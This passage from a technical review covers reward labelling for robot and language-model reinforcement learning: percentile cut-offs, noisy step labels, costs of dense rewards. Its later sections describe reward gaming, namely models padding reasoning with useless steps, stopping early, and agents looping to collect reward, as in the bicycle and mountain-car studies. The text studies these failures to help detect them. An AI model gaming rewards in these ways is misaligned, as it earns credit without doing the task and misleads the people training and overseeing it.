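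Labelling every human correction positive can make the share of positive labels much larger than the percentile cut-off implies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compared its method with a version of RECAP that labelled all human corrections positive, along with actions above the 70th percentile. For a phone-packaging task, corrections made up 58.4% of the frames in 978 earlier attempts and 4.5% in 458 newer ones. If the attempts were equally long and corrections scored about the same as other frames, about 59% of all frames would be positive, rather than 30%.

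The policy trained on those labels packaged the phone in 90 of 120 trials, compared with 95 for the policy it started from. A gap of five trials could easily be chance, but the extra training did not noticeably improve performance on this task. The labels may have marked too many actions as good, though the researchers also changed the value function and ran only one cycle.

### Testing the positive share

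*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the positive share. Its policy outputs 20 actions at a time, and a value function scores each group of 20. The researchers trained policies with six cut-offs, keeping the scores, the data and the amount of training the same. They tested the policies in simulation on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera angle, and on a randomised set of two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0.

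| Positive actions | LIBERO-Plus success | RoboTwin success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 83.2% | 41.4% |
| Top 20% | 84.2% | 42.6% |
| Top 30% | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Top 40% | 84.5% | 43.0% |
| Top 50% | 83.8% | 42.3% |
| Advantage above 0 | 83.5% | 41.8% |
| No labels, plain imitation | 81.6% | 39.8% |

Every cut-off did better than plain imitation, and 30% did best in both simulators. The figures are averages over five training runs. On LIBERO-Plus, the standard deviation across runs was about 1 point or less for each cut-off, so the 2.5-point lead over the next-best cut-off is unlikely to be chance.

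Zhao and colleagues suggest that a smaller share gives the policy too few behaviours to copy and a larger one lets in worse actions, but they did not measure either effect. They warn that 30% isn't the best share in every case. They tested one fixed collection of data, so the best share could change as the robot improves. For a new robot, they recommend choosing the cut-off on separate validation attempts.

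Other tests confirm that the labels carry useful information. When the researchers shuffled them within each task, success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 81.7%, about the same as plain imitation. When they prompted the trained policy for negative actions, success fell to 66.8%. Discarding the negative actions gave 83.4%, so the policy seems to learn something from bad actions that are labeled as bad.

Wrong labels reduce success about as much as a poor cut-off. Flipping a random 10% of the labels on the robot's own attempts lowered the success rate from 87.0% to 83.8%, the same rate as labelling half of the actions positive. Improving the scores may therefore help as much as finding the right percentile.

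### Scoring attempts the value function has not seen

A value function can memorise its training data. If it has trained on an attempt that ended in success, it may predict success from the first frame of that attempt. The robot's later good actions then raise the prediction only slightly and may get negative labels.

In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by dividing the attempts into five groups. They trained a value function on four groups and used it to score the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every group. They also smoothed each sequence of predictions to remove rapid fluctuations before calculating the 50-step advantages. In one recorded recovery, the standard value function's prediction rose before the gripper closed on the object. With their changes, the prediction rose mainly as the gripper closed, which makes more sense.

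The researchers then tested both versions of RECAP on a real robot that had to pick up an Ethernet cable, pass it between its arms and plug it into a computer. Both versions used the same 1,672 recorded attempts and demonstrations. The standard version succeeded in 18 of 25 scenarios, and the new version succeeded in those 18 and six more, for a total of 24. If the two policies were equally good, all six differences would favour the same one only about 3% of the time. However, another training run of either version could give a different result.

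The gain was smaller in simulation. Over 1,400 trials, the success rate rose from 76.5% to 79.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.4 points for the difference. Simply imitating an automated expert's corrections did better than either version, at 82.1%.

The researchers changed the grouping and the smoothing together, so their results don't show which one helped. Zhao and colleagues tested grouping alone, with mixed results. On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 84.8% when the value function scored its own training attempts, 87.0% with two groups and 84.7% with five.

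The result for five groups also makes the best positive share less certain. Value functions trained with five groups were slightly more accurate than those trained with two, and the two sets of positive labels overlapped by 88%. Yet success fell by 2.3 points, almost as much as when the positive share rose from 30% to 40%. If such a small change in the labels can affect success this much, the peak at 30% may depend on how the rest of the system is set up.

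### Predicting the label directly

Small errors matter most near the cut-off, where they can change a label from positive to negative. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training a network to predict the label directly. The network compares two camera frames from the same attempt and predicts whether the second shows clear progress over the first. In training, a pair counted as progress if the second frame came more than 30 frames after the first in a standard demonstration.

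The policy trained on the direct labels stacked bowls in 21 of 30 real-robot trials, compared with 15 and 17 for two methods that put a cut-off on a score. It hung a key in 12 of 30 trials, compared with 8 and 10. These differences are small for 30 trials.

The results may also reflect how many actions each method labelled positive. The researchers say they applied RECAP's 30% rule to the score-based methods. But on bowl stacking, those methods gave positive labels to about 71% of the frames that people had marked as good, and people had marked only short periods after planned mistakes as bad. The score-based methods must have labelled well over half of all frames positive, so the rule may have excluded the bottom 30% instead of keeping the top 30%. The direct method found 79% of the good frames with almost the same precision, so it labelled even more frames positive.

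A well-chosen cut-off does little if the policy barely responds to the label, so how the label enters the policy matters too. When the researchers fed the same direct labels into every layer of the network that produces the movements, instead of adding them to the written instruction, successful trials rose from 21 to 27 for bowls and from 12 to 17 for keys.

### A reward that depends on what the robot sees

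RECAP's reward is −1 at every step, whether the robot is holding an object securely or about to drop it. The value function can learn the difference only from how attempts ended. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) replaced the fixed −1 with a score for each camera image. They used a vision network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measured the average distance from that list to those of the ten most similar images in the policy's training data. The less familiar the image was by this measure, the lower the reward. They kept the large penalty for failure and labelled 30% of actions positive.

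The new reward helped most when failures were easy to see. With it, the robot unplugged an Ethernet cable in 87% of trials, compared with 72% with the fixed reward and 46% before practice with either reward. When the robot pulled the lid off a pen, the figures were 52%, 48% and 42%, and the difference between the two rewards was too small to be reliable. Most failures with the pen happened when a correct grasp slipped, which the camera could hardly detect. In simulation, the new reward raised average success from 77.2% to 78.4%, a small gain compared with the variation between training runs.

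Practice with either reward also lowered the success rate when the simulator changed the layout of the objects, from 77.8% to 64.0%. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suggest that these scenes looked familiar even though they required different movements, so neither reward could identify mistakes early.

Distance from familiar images measures quality only indirectly. An unusual but successful recovery could lower the reward, and a robot could raise it by staying in familiar positions without making progress. The failure penalty is meant to discourage this kind of stalling.

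### When a lucky action gets a good label

An action's label depends on what happened after it in one attempt, so a bad action can get a good label by luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) raised a similar objection to policies that take a desired return as an input. If a gamble sometimes produces a high return by luck, such a policy may learn to gamble when the desired return is high.

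Suppose a robot can flatten a shirt in two ways and uses each in half of its attempts. Smoothing it by hand always takes 10 seconds. Flinging it onto the table takes 5 seconds in 30% of attempts, but otherwise leaves the shirt crumpled and takes 20 seconds. Flinging takes 15.5 seconds on average, and the average across both methods is 12.75 seconds.

Compared with that average, smoothing has an advantage of 2.75 seconds, a lucky fling 7.75 and an unlucky one −7.25. With a cut-off of 0, every smoothing and every lucky fling is labelled positive. The positive policy then smooths the shirt 77% of the time and takes 11.3 seconds on average, which is faster than before training. With a cut-off of 5, only the lucky flings are labelled positive. The positive policy then always flings the shirt, but it can't control whether a fling is lucky, so it takes 15.5 seconds on average, which is slower than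 before training.

Amin and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee that the positive policy is at least as good as the original if actions with a higher true advantage are more likely to get a positive label. This condition holds with a cut-off of 0, because smoothing is always labelled positive and flinging only 30% of the time. With a cut-off of 5, smoothing is never labelled positive but flinging still is 30% of the time, so the guarantee no longer applies.

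Strong guidance with a cut-off of 0 is less affected by this kind of luck. At β = 3, the policy smooths the shirt 97% of the time, because smoothing gets a positive label more often. But guidance depends on how often an action beats the cut-off, not by how much. Suppose snatching a cup saves one second nine times out of ten and loses a minute the tenth time, when the coffee spills. Snatching then loses about 5 seconds on average, but 90% of its labels are positive.

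A shorter scoring period makes the labels depend less on luck. RECAP's 50-step advantage counts what happened in the next second and uses the value function's prediction of the average outcome after that. If the robot makes a mistake and happens to recover a minute later, the recovery doesn't improve the mistake's label. But a fling that happens to land well during that second still gets credit. In pre-training, the advantage covers the whole attempt, so luck at any later point can affect the label.

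Designers can also average over many similar attempts. Paster and colleagues grouped attempts and conditioned the policy on each group's average return. Or designers can train a network to predict each action's average result, Q(s, a), and label the action by Q(s, a) − V(s). An accurate network would give flinging an advantage of −2.75 every time, even when it happened to work.

The network's own errors can outweigh this benefit. Zhao and colleagues compared labels based on predicted results with labels based on the results of the recorded attempt. Labels from predicted results gave 84.5% success on LIBERO-Plus and 43.5% on RoboTwin, compared with 87.0% and 45.2% for labels from recorded results. Chance may play a smaller part in these simulators than with real cloth or liquids, where predicted results could be more useful.

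## Whether frequent but imperfect feedback speeds up learning

Every cut-off leaves some labels wrong. Whether the labels still help a learner depends on how often they are wrong and whether the same steps are mislabeled every time.

For example, a lock with ten two-way switches has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and only one opens it. If the learner guesses at random and finds out only whether the lock opened, it needs 1,024 attempts on average. If it also gets a correct label for each switch, it knows the combination after one attempt, because it can flip every switch labelled bad.

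### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. After one attempt, the learner gets the whole combination right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). But it can make more attempts and choose the setting that most labels indicate for each switch. With 15 attempts, the majority is right for any one switch 99.6% of the time, and for all ten switches 96% of the time.

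| Feedback | Attempts needed for a 96% chance of success |
|---|---|
| Labels never wrong | 1 |
| Labels wrong 20% of the time | 15 |
| Labels wrong 40% of the time | about 170 |
| Labels wrong 45% of the time | about 690 |
| Final result only, random tries | about 3,300 |

Even labels that are barely better than coin tosses save attempts here, because their errors are random and cancel out.

Now suppose that nine labels are always right and the label for the fourth switch is always wrong. The learner gets nine switches right and one wrong, however many labels it collects. This is a systematic error, and repetition only makes the learner more certain of a combination that doesn't open the lock. The learner can still correct the error by using the final result. If the lock stays shut, it can change one switch at a time and will find the mistake within ten more tries. With up to three systematic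 errors, it might need 175 more tries, still far fewer than 1,024.

Monte Carlo labels contain both random and systematic errors. The error is random when the completing model repairs a faulty line by luck, and systematic when it makes the repair nearly every time.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated evaluation helps a language-model judge. The judge scored pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. A single evaluation scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs, and the average of 16 evaluations did so in 77.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 evaluations would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of the errors were therefore systematic, so the judge repeatedly misjudged the same pairs.

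Changing the question helped a little more. The researchers asked separately whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%.

### How hints reduce exploration

The lock favours step labels because the right setting of each switch doesn't depend on the others and the labels cost nothing. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to rewards.

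In their setting, a designer gives the learner an estimate Ṽ(s) of the reward that the best policy could earn from each state s. The estimate can be wrong, but the true best value V*(s) must satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for some factor β of at least 1. The learner explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Gupta and colleagues change this procedure in two ways. They make the bonus smaller in states with low estimates, and they never let the learner believe that a state is worth more than βṼ(s).

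Suppose β is 2 and the hint gives a corridor a value of 0.3. The corridor can then be worth at most 0.6. If the learner already knows a route worth 0.7, it can ignore the corridor and everything beyond it. With β = 10, the limit would be 3, which rules out nothing if no route can be worth more than 1.

The researchers illustrate this with a maze in which the learner starts in the middle. A good hint lets it skip the half that doesn't contain the goal, which it would otherwise have to explore. Their theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning. The fastest-growing part of the bound depends on the number of states the hint could not rule out, rather than the number in the whole problem.

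The guarantee fails if the hint is too low for a good state. If the corridor is really worth 0.9, the limit of 0.6 is too low, and the learner may never take the best route. The theorem also covers only problems with few enough states for the learner to count its visits to each, which excludes language models and robots with cameras.

Hints can also shorten the horizon, which is how far ahead the learner has to look. Gupta and colleagues credit this explanation to Cheng and colleagues. A learner with a good estimate of future reward can judge an action from the next few steps and use the estimate for the rest. In the lock, correct labels shorten the horizon from ten switches to one. But any systematic error in the estimate then affects every action the learner judges by it.

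### When final results are enough

Step feedback has a smaller advantage in theory than the lock suggests. Jia and colleagues compared recorded attempts that include the true reward for every step with ones that include only the total reward for each attempt. They proved that the totals are enough to learn a good policy without an exponential increase in the number of attempts.

Their method finds step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Suppose the lock displayed how many switches were right. If an attempt scores 6 and flipping only the first switch raises the score to 7, the flip was correct. Eleven attempts, one to start and one for each of the ten switches, reveal the whole combination without step labels. With messier data, the method chooses the step rewards that minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded totals.

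Errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out within an attempt, so the total looks right even though the individual steps are wrong. Jia and colleagues show that this does limited harm if many recorded attempts pass through the same states by different routes. An error before a shared state can't reliably cancel an error after it, because the routes into and out of that state occur in many combinations.

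The proof makes several assumptions:

- The total is the sum of the true step rewards.
- The set of reward functions that the learner considers includes the true one.
- The recorded attempts cover the states and actions that the policies under consideration would reach. (A second version of the result needs coverage of only the best policy.)

The equivalence between the two kinds of feedback also ignores factors that are powers of H, the length of an attempt. The bound on the error grows with H^1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. To keep the same bound for a task ten times as long, a designer would need 1,000 times as many attempts, which is consistent with "no exponential increase" but would matter a great deal in practice.

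The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Suppose the recorded attempts set the ten switches at random. If the state is only the number of the current switch, the best policy takes each right action at most twice as often as the recorded attempts do. But a language model's state includes all the earlier text. If the state here similarly includes all the earlier settings, the best policy reaches its final state 1,024 times as often as the recorded attempts do. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of single tokens, covering the states means covering whole attempts.

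The theorem also doesn't settle how useful step labels are, because it doesn't compare final results with labels that add knowledge beyond the task's own rewards. If the task rewards only the right final answer, the true step rewards in the algebra problem are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which contain no more information than the final result. A person who marks the third line as wrong adds knowledge of algebra that isn't in those rewards.

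*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own attempts. Final results are again enough if a single spread of data could cover all the policies the learner might try. But the paper also includes a two-step problem where learning from final results alone takes far more attempts. The reward in this problem depends on d unknown numbers. With step feedback, the required number of attempts grows with d², so doubling d roughly quadruples it. With final results alone, it grows exponentially, so doubling d roughly squares it.

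They also found that a learner can get stuck if it first fits step rewards to its past results and then explores according to those rewards. It can stay in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the rewards. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and the values together.

### Counting the cost of the labels

None of these theorems accounts for the resources needed to produce a label. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every training method the same budget. They did 1,668 training runs on six small Qwen and Llama models, using competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. Before each study, they wrote down its hypotheses and main comparisons.

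Their main test used a Monte Carlo reward. They cut each solution into six segments and had the learner write four continuations from each of the five cuts. They credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success, in addition to the usual GRPO weight for the whole solution.

Setlur and colleagues showed that rewarding the learner's own progress leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, so it can help mainly by making individual updates less noisy. It helped the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a little, raising accuracy on held-out problems 1.5 percentage points above that of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates.

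But the continuations used 91% of all the generated tokens. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the solution it replaces, one continuation from each of the five cuts takes 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 solution lengths. Four continuations per cut take 10, which is 10/11, or 91%, of the total including the original solution. On a budget of 12.25 million tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the Monte Carlo reward made only 50 and was 14.3 points behind.

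Token counts overstate the difference in computing time, because a computer can generate many continuations at once and doesn't train on them. At equal training time, the Monte Carlo reward was 7.8 points behind. A study with twelve new random seeds showed that using fewer continuations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

| Continuations per cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
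|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |

Those comparisons stop early in training, so Singh and colleagues also trained with four dense rewards for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use its whole token budget. None did better than ordinary GRPO. The reward with four continuations was 3.3 points behind, and a version that also trained on the continuations was 5.2 behind. The other two, one with a single continuation per cut and one that took four training steps on each batch, were both 1.1 behind. For the single-continuation reward, that gap could be due to chance.

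A source of step feedback that takes less compute came closest to speeding up learning. The researchers trained a small predictor to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal activity, which needs no continuations. With the same number of tokens, one form of this feedback finished 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and another finished 0.4 points behind. But the predictor added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time both forms finished behind GRPO, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

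### Accurate feedback with too much weight

In a separate study, Singh and colleagues gave each method 32 updates at a higher learning rate and varied the weight of the Monte Carlo reward. Accuracy was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO's at weights of 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5.

Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the reward did not seem to push the model in the wrong direction. Singh and colleagues compared the part of the update that came from treating steps differently with a separate estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The two agreed at 0.97 or better throughout, where 1 is perfect agreement. Over the same period, the model's word choice became much more random, and the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with low weights. The researchers think the model over-optimised the reward, but they did not establish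 the cause.

This result makes quick tests of a dense reward less reassuring. Even if the reward pushes the model in a useful direction on one batch of solutions, training may still go badly. A more careful version of that test, which also accounted for noise and token use, ranked the three Monte Carlo rewards correctly. But it overestimated the accuracy of every reward the researchers checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points, about the size of the gains they were trying to detect.

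### Choosing problems instead of labelling steps

Singh and colleagues had more success choosing which problems to train on. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so a problem that the model solves about half the time should be the most useful. For each update, they drew 24 problems and used a small predictor to estimate the model's chance of solving each one. They then trained on the six closest to 50% and two others chosen at random.

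With equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0.8 points on the Qwen2.5 model. With equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also appeared on 1,543 new problems. Choosing eight of the 24 problems at random gave no such gain. The other four models did not clearly benefit on the same set of problems.

The usual explanation for the gain, that selection produces more groups with both right and wrong answers, is incomplete. Selection raised the share of such groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Whether the available problems were too hard mattered more. When the model was likely to fail most of them, choosing problems with a chance of success near 50% moved training toward easier ones, and this usually helped. The same rule didn't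 help when the model was likely to solve most of the problems, where it moved training toward harder ones. The researchers correctly predicted the result in five of six further tests. In two of these tests, they selected problems with a 25% chance of success, and the gain disappeared.

The selection method's gain came mainly from faster early learning. When the researchers doubled the training budget for the Qwen3 model, the method's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the selection method on both models.

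### A checker that accepted the wrong format

The outcome reward in the same experiments had a systematic error. The instructions called for a final answer in a box, but the checker also accepted the last number in a solution if there was no box. In some runs, the model gradually stopped boxing its answers, with or without the new methods. Up to 49 of the 408 evaluations in one study showed this drift. The researchers then repeated the affected studies with a checker that accepted only boxed answers, and found no drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of accuracy.

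The lenient checker did not make the model get more problems wrong. But a test that required the box would have shown a drop of more than 10 points in the runs that drifted, and a researcher could have blamed the training method.

The study covered only mathematics problems and models of up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers limited solutions to 380 or 768 tokens, depending on the experiment. At the shorter limit, 73% of the first solutions hit the limit before finishing, so part of what the models learned was to finish within it. The researchers used numerical rewards without a cut-off, and they did not test labels from people or from a separately trained PRM. They also adapted published methods to their own training procedure instead of reproducing them. One of those methods, VinePPO, had originally reached the best accuracy of an older algorithm, PPO, in as little as a third of the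 time.

### Faster learning on robots

Results from robotics are more favourable. Kwok and colleagues used their language-model judge to score a simulated robot's progress from camera images, and added the score to the reward for completing the task. On a task that involved picking up a ketchup bottle, the robot needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach a given success rate. Its final success rate was also higher, at 76% compared with 69%, averaged over five runs.

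They also tried the judge on mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It scored whole solutions by the quality of their reasoning, so even unanimous groups could contribute to the update. This reduced the number of updates needed by a factor of only about 1.1. Both figures count training steps and exclude the judge's computation.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, obtained step feedback without a judge. They trained a classifier on the robot's own past attempts to tell whether an action in a given state came from a success or a failure. If the classifier gives a probability f of success, the extra reward is proportional to

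log(f / (1 − f)),

within fixed limits. The reward changes sign at f = 0.5. An action that is three times as common in successes as in failures has f = 0.75 and a score of +1.1, while one that is equally common in both has a score of 0. Steps that every attempt contains therefore earn nothing. The robot keeps adding new attempts to both groups, so the scores change as it improves.

The researchers tested this on π0, an earlier version of the robot policy that Amin and colleagues trained. On four simulated tasks that the policy initially completed 10% to 30% of the time, it needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success with the extra reward as with the outcome reward alone. They also trained a different policy on a real robot arm, which had to move a toy ear of corn into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. With the extra reward, the arm succeeded more than 80% of the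 time on each task. With only the outcome reward, it did not improve on the first two. Each point on these learning curves comes from only 20 trials, but the difference on those two tasks is large.

Tsao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new reward is also best at the real task, if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Otherwise, an action could earn a good score because it once succeeded by luck. The proof also assumes exact counts of past states and actions, which the classifier only approximates.

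Frequent feedback does not always change where a learner ends up. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to rotate a crystal until one of its symmetry axes lined up with an X-ray beam. The system saw only the pattern of spots that the X-rays produced. The dense reward for a rotation at step t was

100 × (previous angle − new angle) / (starting angle × √t),

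where each angle is the distance to the nearest target. If the crystal starts 40 degrees away and the first rotation brings it 10 degrees closer, the reward is 25. The same improvement on the second step earns about 18, so the system has a reason to hurry. It gets a further 100 for coming within 5 degrees of the target.

For comparison, Oppliger and colleagues also tried a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the target. On cubic crystals, the system learned more slowly with this reward but performed equally well by the end. The target was easy to reach by chance because a cubic crystal has several equivalent axes and the system could turn it by up to 10 degrees at a time. The dense reward was exact because training took place in a simulator, where the crystal's orientation was known. In this study, frequent feedback without errors therefore shortened training but did not improve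 final performance.

### Problems the learner almost never solves

Sparse feedback can fail completely when success is too rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition math problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time.

When the researchers rewarded the model only for the right answer, its success rate rose to 10.2% and stopped there. They then had a language model give partial credit for five parts of the correct solution, with more credit for later parts, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. This shows that step feedback can lead a model to a solution it rarely finds by itself. But the researchers tested the model on the same problem they trained it on, and they had to know the solution to design the partial credit.

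Partial credit did not always lead to a full solution. Clay and colleagues first trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct solution. When they then trained it with the dense reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it did not reach the right answer in any of 128 test attempts.

A second experiment shows that the best kind of feedback can depend on the learner's starting point. The task was to produce a particular 14-word film quotation. A small Qwen3 model that initially did so 0.5% of the time reached 10% with a reward for exact matches, and almost 50% with a reward for getting close to the right spelling. A copy that started at 14% reached 98.7% with the exact-match reward and did worse with the spelling reward. The spelling reward gave the first model a way to start, but Clay and colleagues suggest that it gave the second too much credit for near misses, so exact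 matches earned too little extra.

### When step feedback is worth its cost

The results disagree less once the cost of the labels is included. Suppose labels let a learner reach the same performance in s times fewer updates, but add a fraction c to the cost of each update. They save resources when

1 + c < s.

With the 1.8-fold speed-up on the ketchup task, a judge is worth using if it adds less than 80% to the compute for each training step. With the 1.1-fold speed-up in mathematics, the limit is 10%. In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, the Monte Carlo reward used nearly 12 times as many tokens per update and nearly 4 times as much training time. It fell far short of reducing the number of updates by those factors, which it needed to do to offset the extra tokens and time.

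Labels are more likely to meet this condition on a real robot, because each attempt takes time and often needs a person to reset the scene. A classifier that reuses past attempts adds some computation but requires no extra robot movements. In text tasks, each attempt takes little time or computation, so a designer can often use the resources that labeling would require for more attempts and updates instead.

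The possible speed-up is also larger when the learner rarely succeeds. Singh and colleagues' models could already solve some of their training problems, so they could learn from the final answers. Clay and colleagues' model nearly always failed, and the real robot arm did not improve on two tasks without extra feedback. In such cases s can be very large, because the learner might never reach the same performance from final results alone.

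Step labels help more on longer tasks. If the lock has 20 switches instead of ten, random tries take about a million attempts on average. With labels that are wrong 20% of the time, 19 attempts still find the combination about 97% of the time. But Monte Carlo labels also take more compute as the number of steps grows. By the same rough calculation as before, four continuations from every step boundary add text equal to 10 times the length of a six-step solution, or 58 times the length of a 30-step one. A judge or PRM that reads each solution once avoids this increase, although rereading the solution doesn't remove its systematic errors.

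## How adding up labels can reward the wrong behaviour

Step labels worked well on the lock because every attempt had exactly ten switches, so the only way to get more good labels was to set more switches correctly. A language model can write any number of steps, so if training adds up the labels, the model can raise its total by adding steps that don't help, even if every label is correct.

### How to recognise label gaming

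Label gaming means earning good labels without making the intended progress. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, distinguish between learning and task objectives, which helps to detect it. The learning objective is the quantity that training maximises, such as the sum of the labels. The task objective is what the person giving the labels wants, such as a robot that drives to its owner. An agent can score highly on its learning objective and still do the task badly.

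To test for label gaming, researchers can track the labels alongside a measure of the goal that is not used in training, such as the share of correct answers. If the labels keep improving while that measure stalls or falls, the learner is probably gaming the labels.

Slow learning looks different from gaming because the label scores and the independent measure both stay nearly flat. Random labelling errors look different too. If a judge mislabels a random 20% of steps, training becomes noisier, but the learner can't learn to trigger the mistakes, so the label scores and the independent measure still tend to rise together.

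The test can also raise a false alarm. In the experiment by Clay and colleagues, one model's partial credit rose to about 0.6 although it never reached the right answer. The model may have been learning real parts of the solution, and the only way to tell is to read its attempts.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common ways that reasoning models game their rewards. Models reason without ever solving the problem, write too few steps or very short ones, repeat themselves, or reach right answers by wrong logic. All of these except the wrong logic can come from how training adds up the labels.

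### Padding and early stopping

Suppose a good label earns +1, a bad label earns −1, and the cut-off labels a share p of steps good. The average step then earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

This is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if p is below it, so the cut-off decides whether an extra step pays.

Suppose also that a right answer earns 5. A model can write a ten-step solution that is right 80% of the time, guess in one step and be right 5% of the time, or write 100 steps of remarks and never answer. The table gives the expected total for each, assuming every step has the same chance of a good label.

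| Positive share | Average step earns | Ten-step solution | One-step guess | 100 steps of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | 12 | 1.05 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −2 | −0.35 | −60 |

With a lenient cut-off that labels 90% of steps good, padding earns far more than solving the problem. A larger reward for the right answer only increases the amount of padding required. If a right answer earned 100, the ten-step solution would total 88, and 111 steps of padding would still earn more. A model can also pad a solution and then answer correctly, which earns both rewards.

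With a strict cut-off that labels 20% of steps good, the labels for the ten steps add up to −6, and the right answer adds only 4 on average, for a total of −2. The one-step guess loses less, so training favours guessing. In this example, the full solution scores higher than the guess only if more than about 29% of steps are labelled good.

An even split between good and bad labels protects only against adding average steps, and the learner can choose to add steps that score better than average. With labels of +1 and −1, a restatement of the question that gets a good label 95% of the time earns +0.9 on average, whatever other steps earn. Training makes such steps more common, so the share of good labels rises.

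Lightman and colleagues tried two ways of handling neutral steps, one of which counted them as good. Adding up those labels would also reward a learner for every true but useless step.

Changing the numbers attached to the labels doesn't remove the problem. If good steps score 1 and bad ones 0, an extra step can never lower the total, so every cut-off encourages padding. Scoring them 0 and −1 instead encourages stopping early at every cut-off, because an extra step can never raise the total. The rewards behind RECAP's value function are an extreme case, because every time step subtracts 1. Without the large penalty for failure, a robot that dropped the cup at once would score better than one that slowly made an espresso. RECAP's good-or-bad labels, which come from a percentile cut-off, don't carry this risk because training never adds them up.

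### Loops that earn reward forever

Researchers met this problem long before they trained language models to reason. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received extra reward for moving toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer. Each reward was accurate, because the bicycle was getting closer to the goal when the agent received it.

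Human approval can have the same effect, as Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In their experiments, people taught agents by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. In earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

With such generous feedback, an agent can often find a series of actions that returns it to where it started and gives it a net positive reward. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, and the agent can then collect no more reward, so it gets more by repeating the circuit.

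A circuit's value depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full and an endless circuit has infinite value. With γ = 0.99, a circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any route to the goal can earn. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and has no reason to plan a circuit.

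Knox and Stone tested this on the mountain car task, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one. They turned the feedback from 19 people into 19 reward models and trained agents on each. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, meaning the car had not reached the goal after 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the models. Yet for every model, the agent earned more predicted human reward per attempt with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Reward rose while performance on the task fell, which meets the test for label gaming.

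The 19 people had taught agents that used γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people each taught a simulated robot that used one of five discount factors from the start to cross a small grid. Agents with higher discount factors again reached the goal less often. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit. These included half of the models from people who had given more punishment than reward, so a stricter trainer is not enough to prevent circuits.

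Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the incentive to loop, but the trainer then has to guide every move. In their later article, Knox and Stone instead returned the agent to the start whenever it reached the goal, so it could keep collecting reward after finishing. Agents then generally did well with any discount factor below 1. This worked when the agent could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. When it updated mainly the squares near its current position, as many learning methods do, mostly positive feedback caused problems again.

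### A model that repeated its critiques

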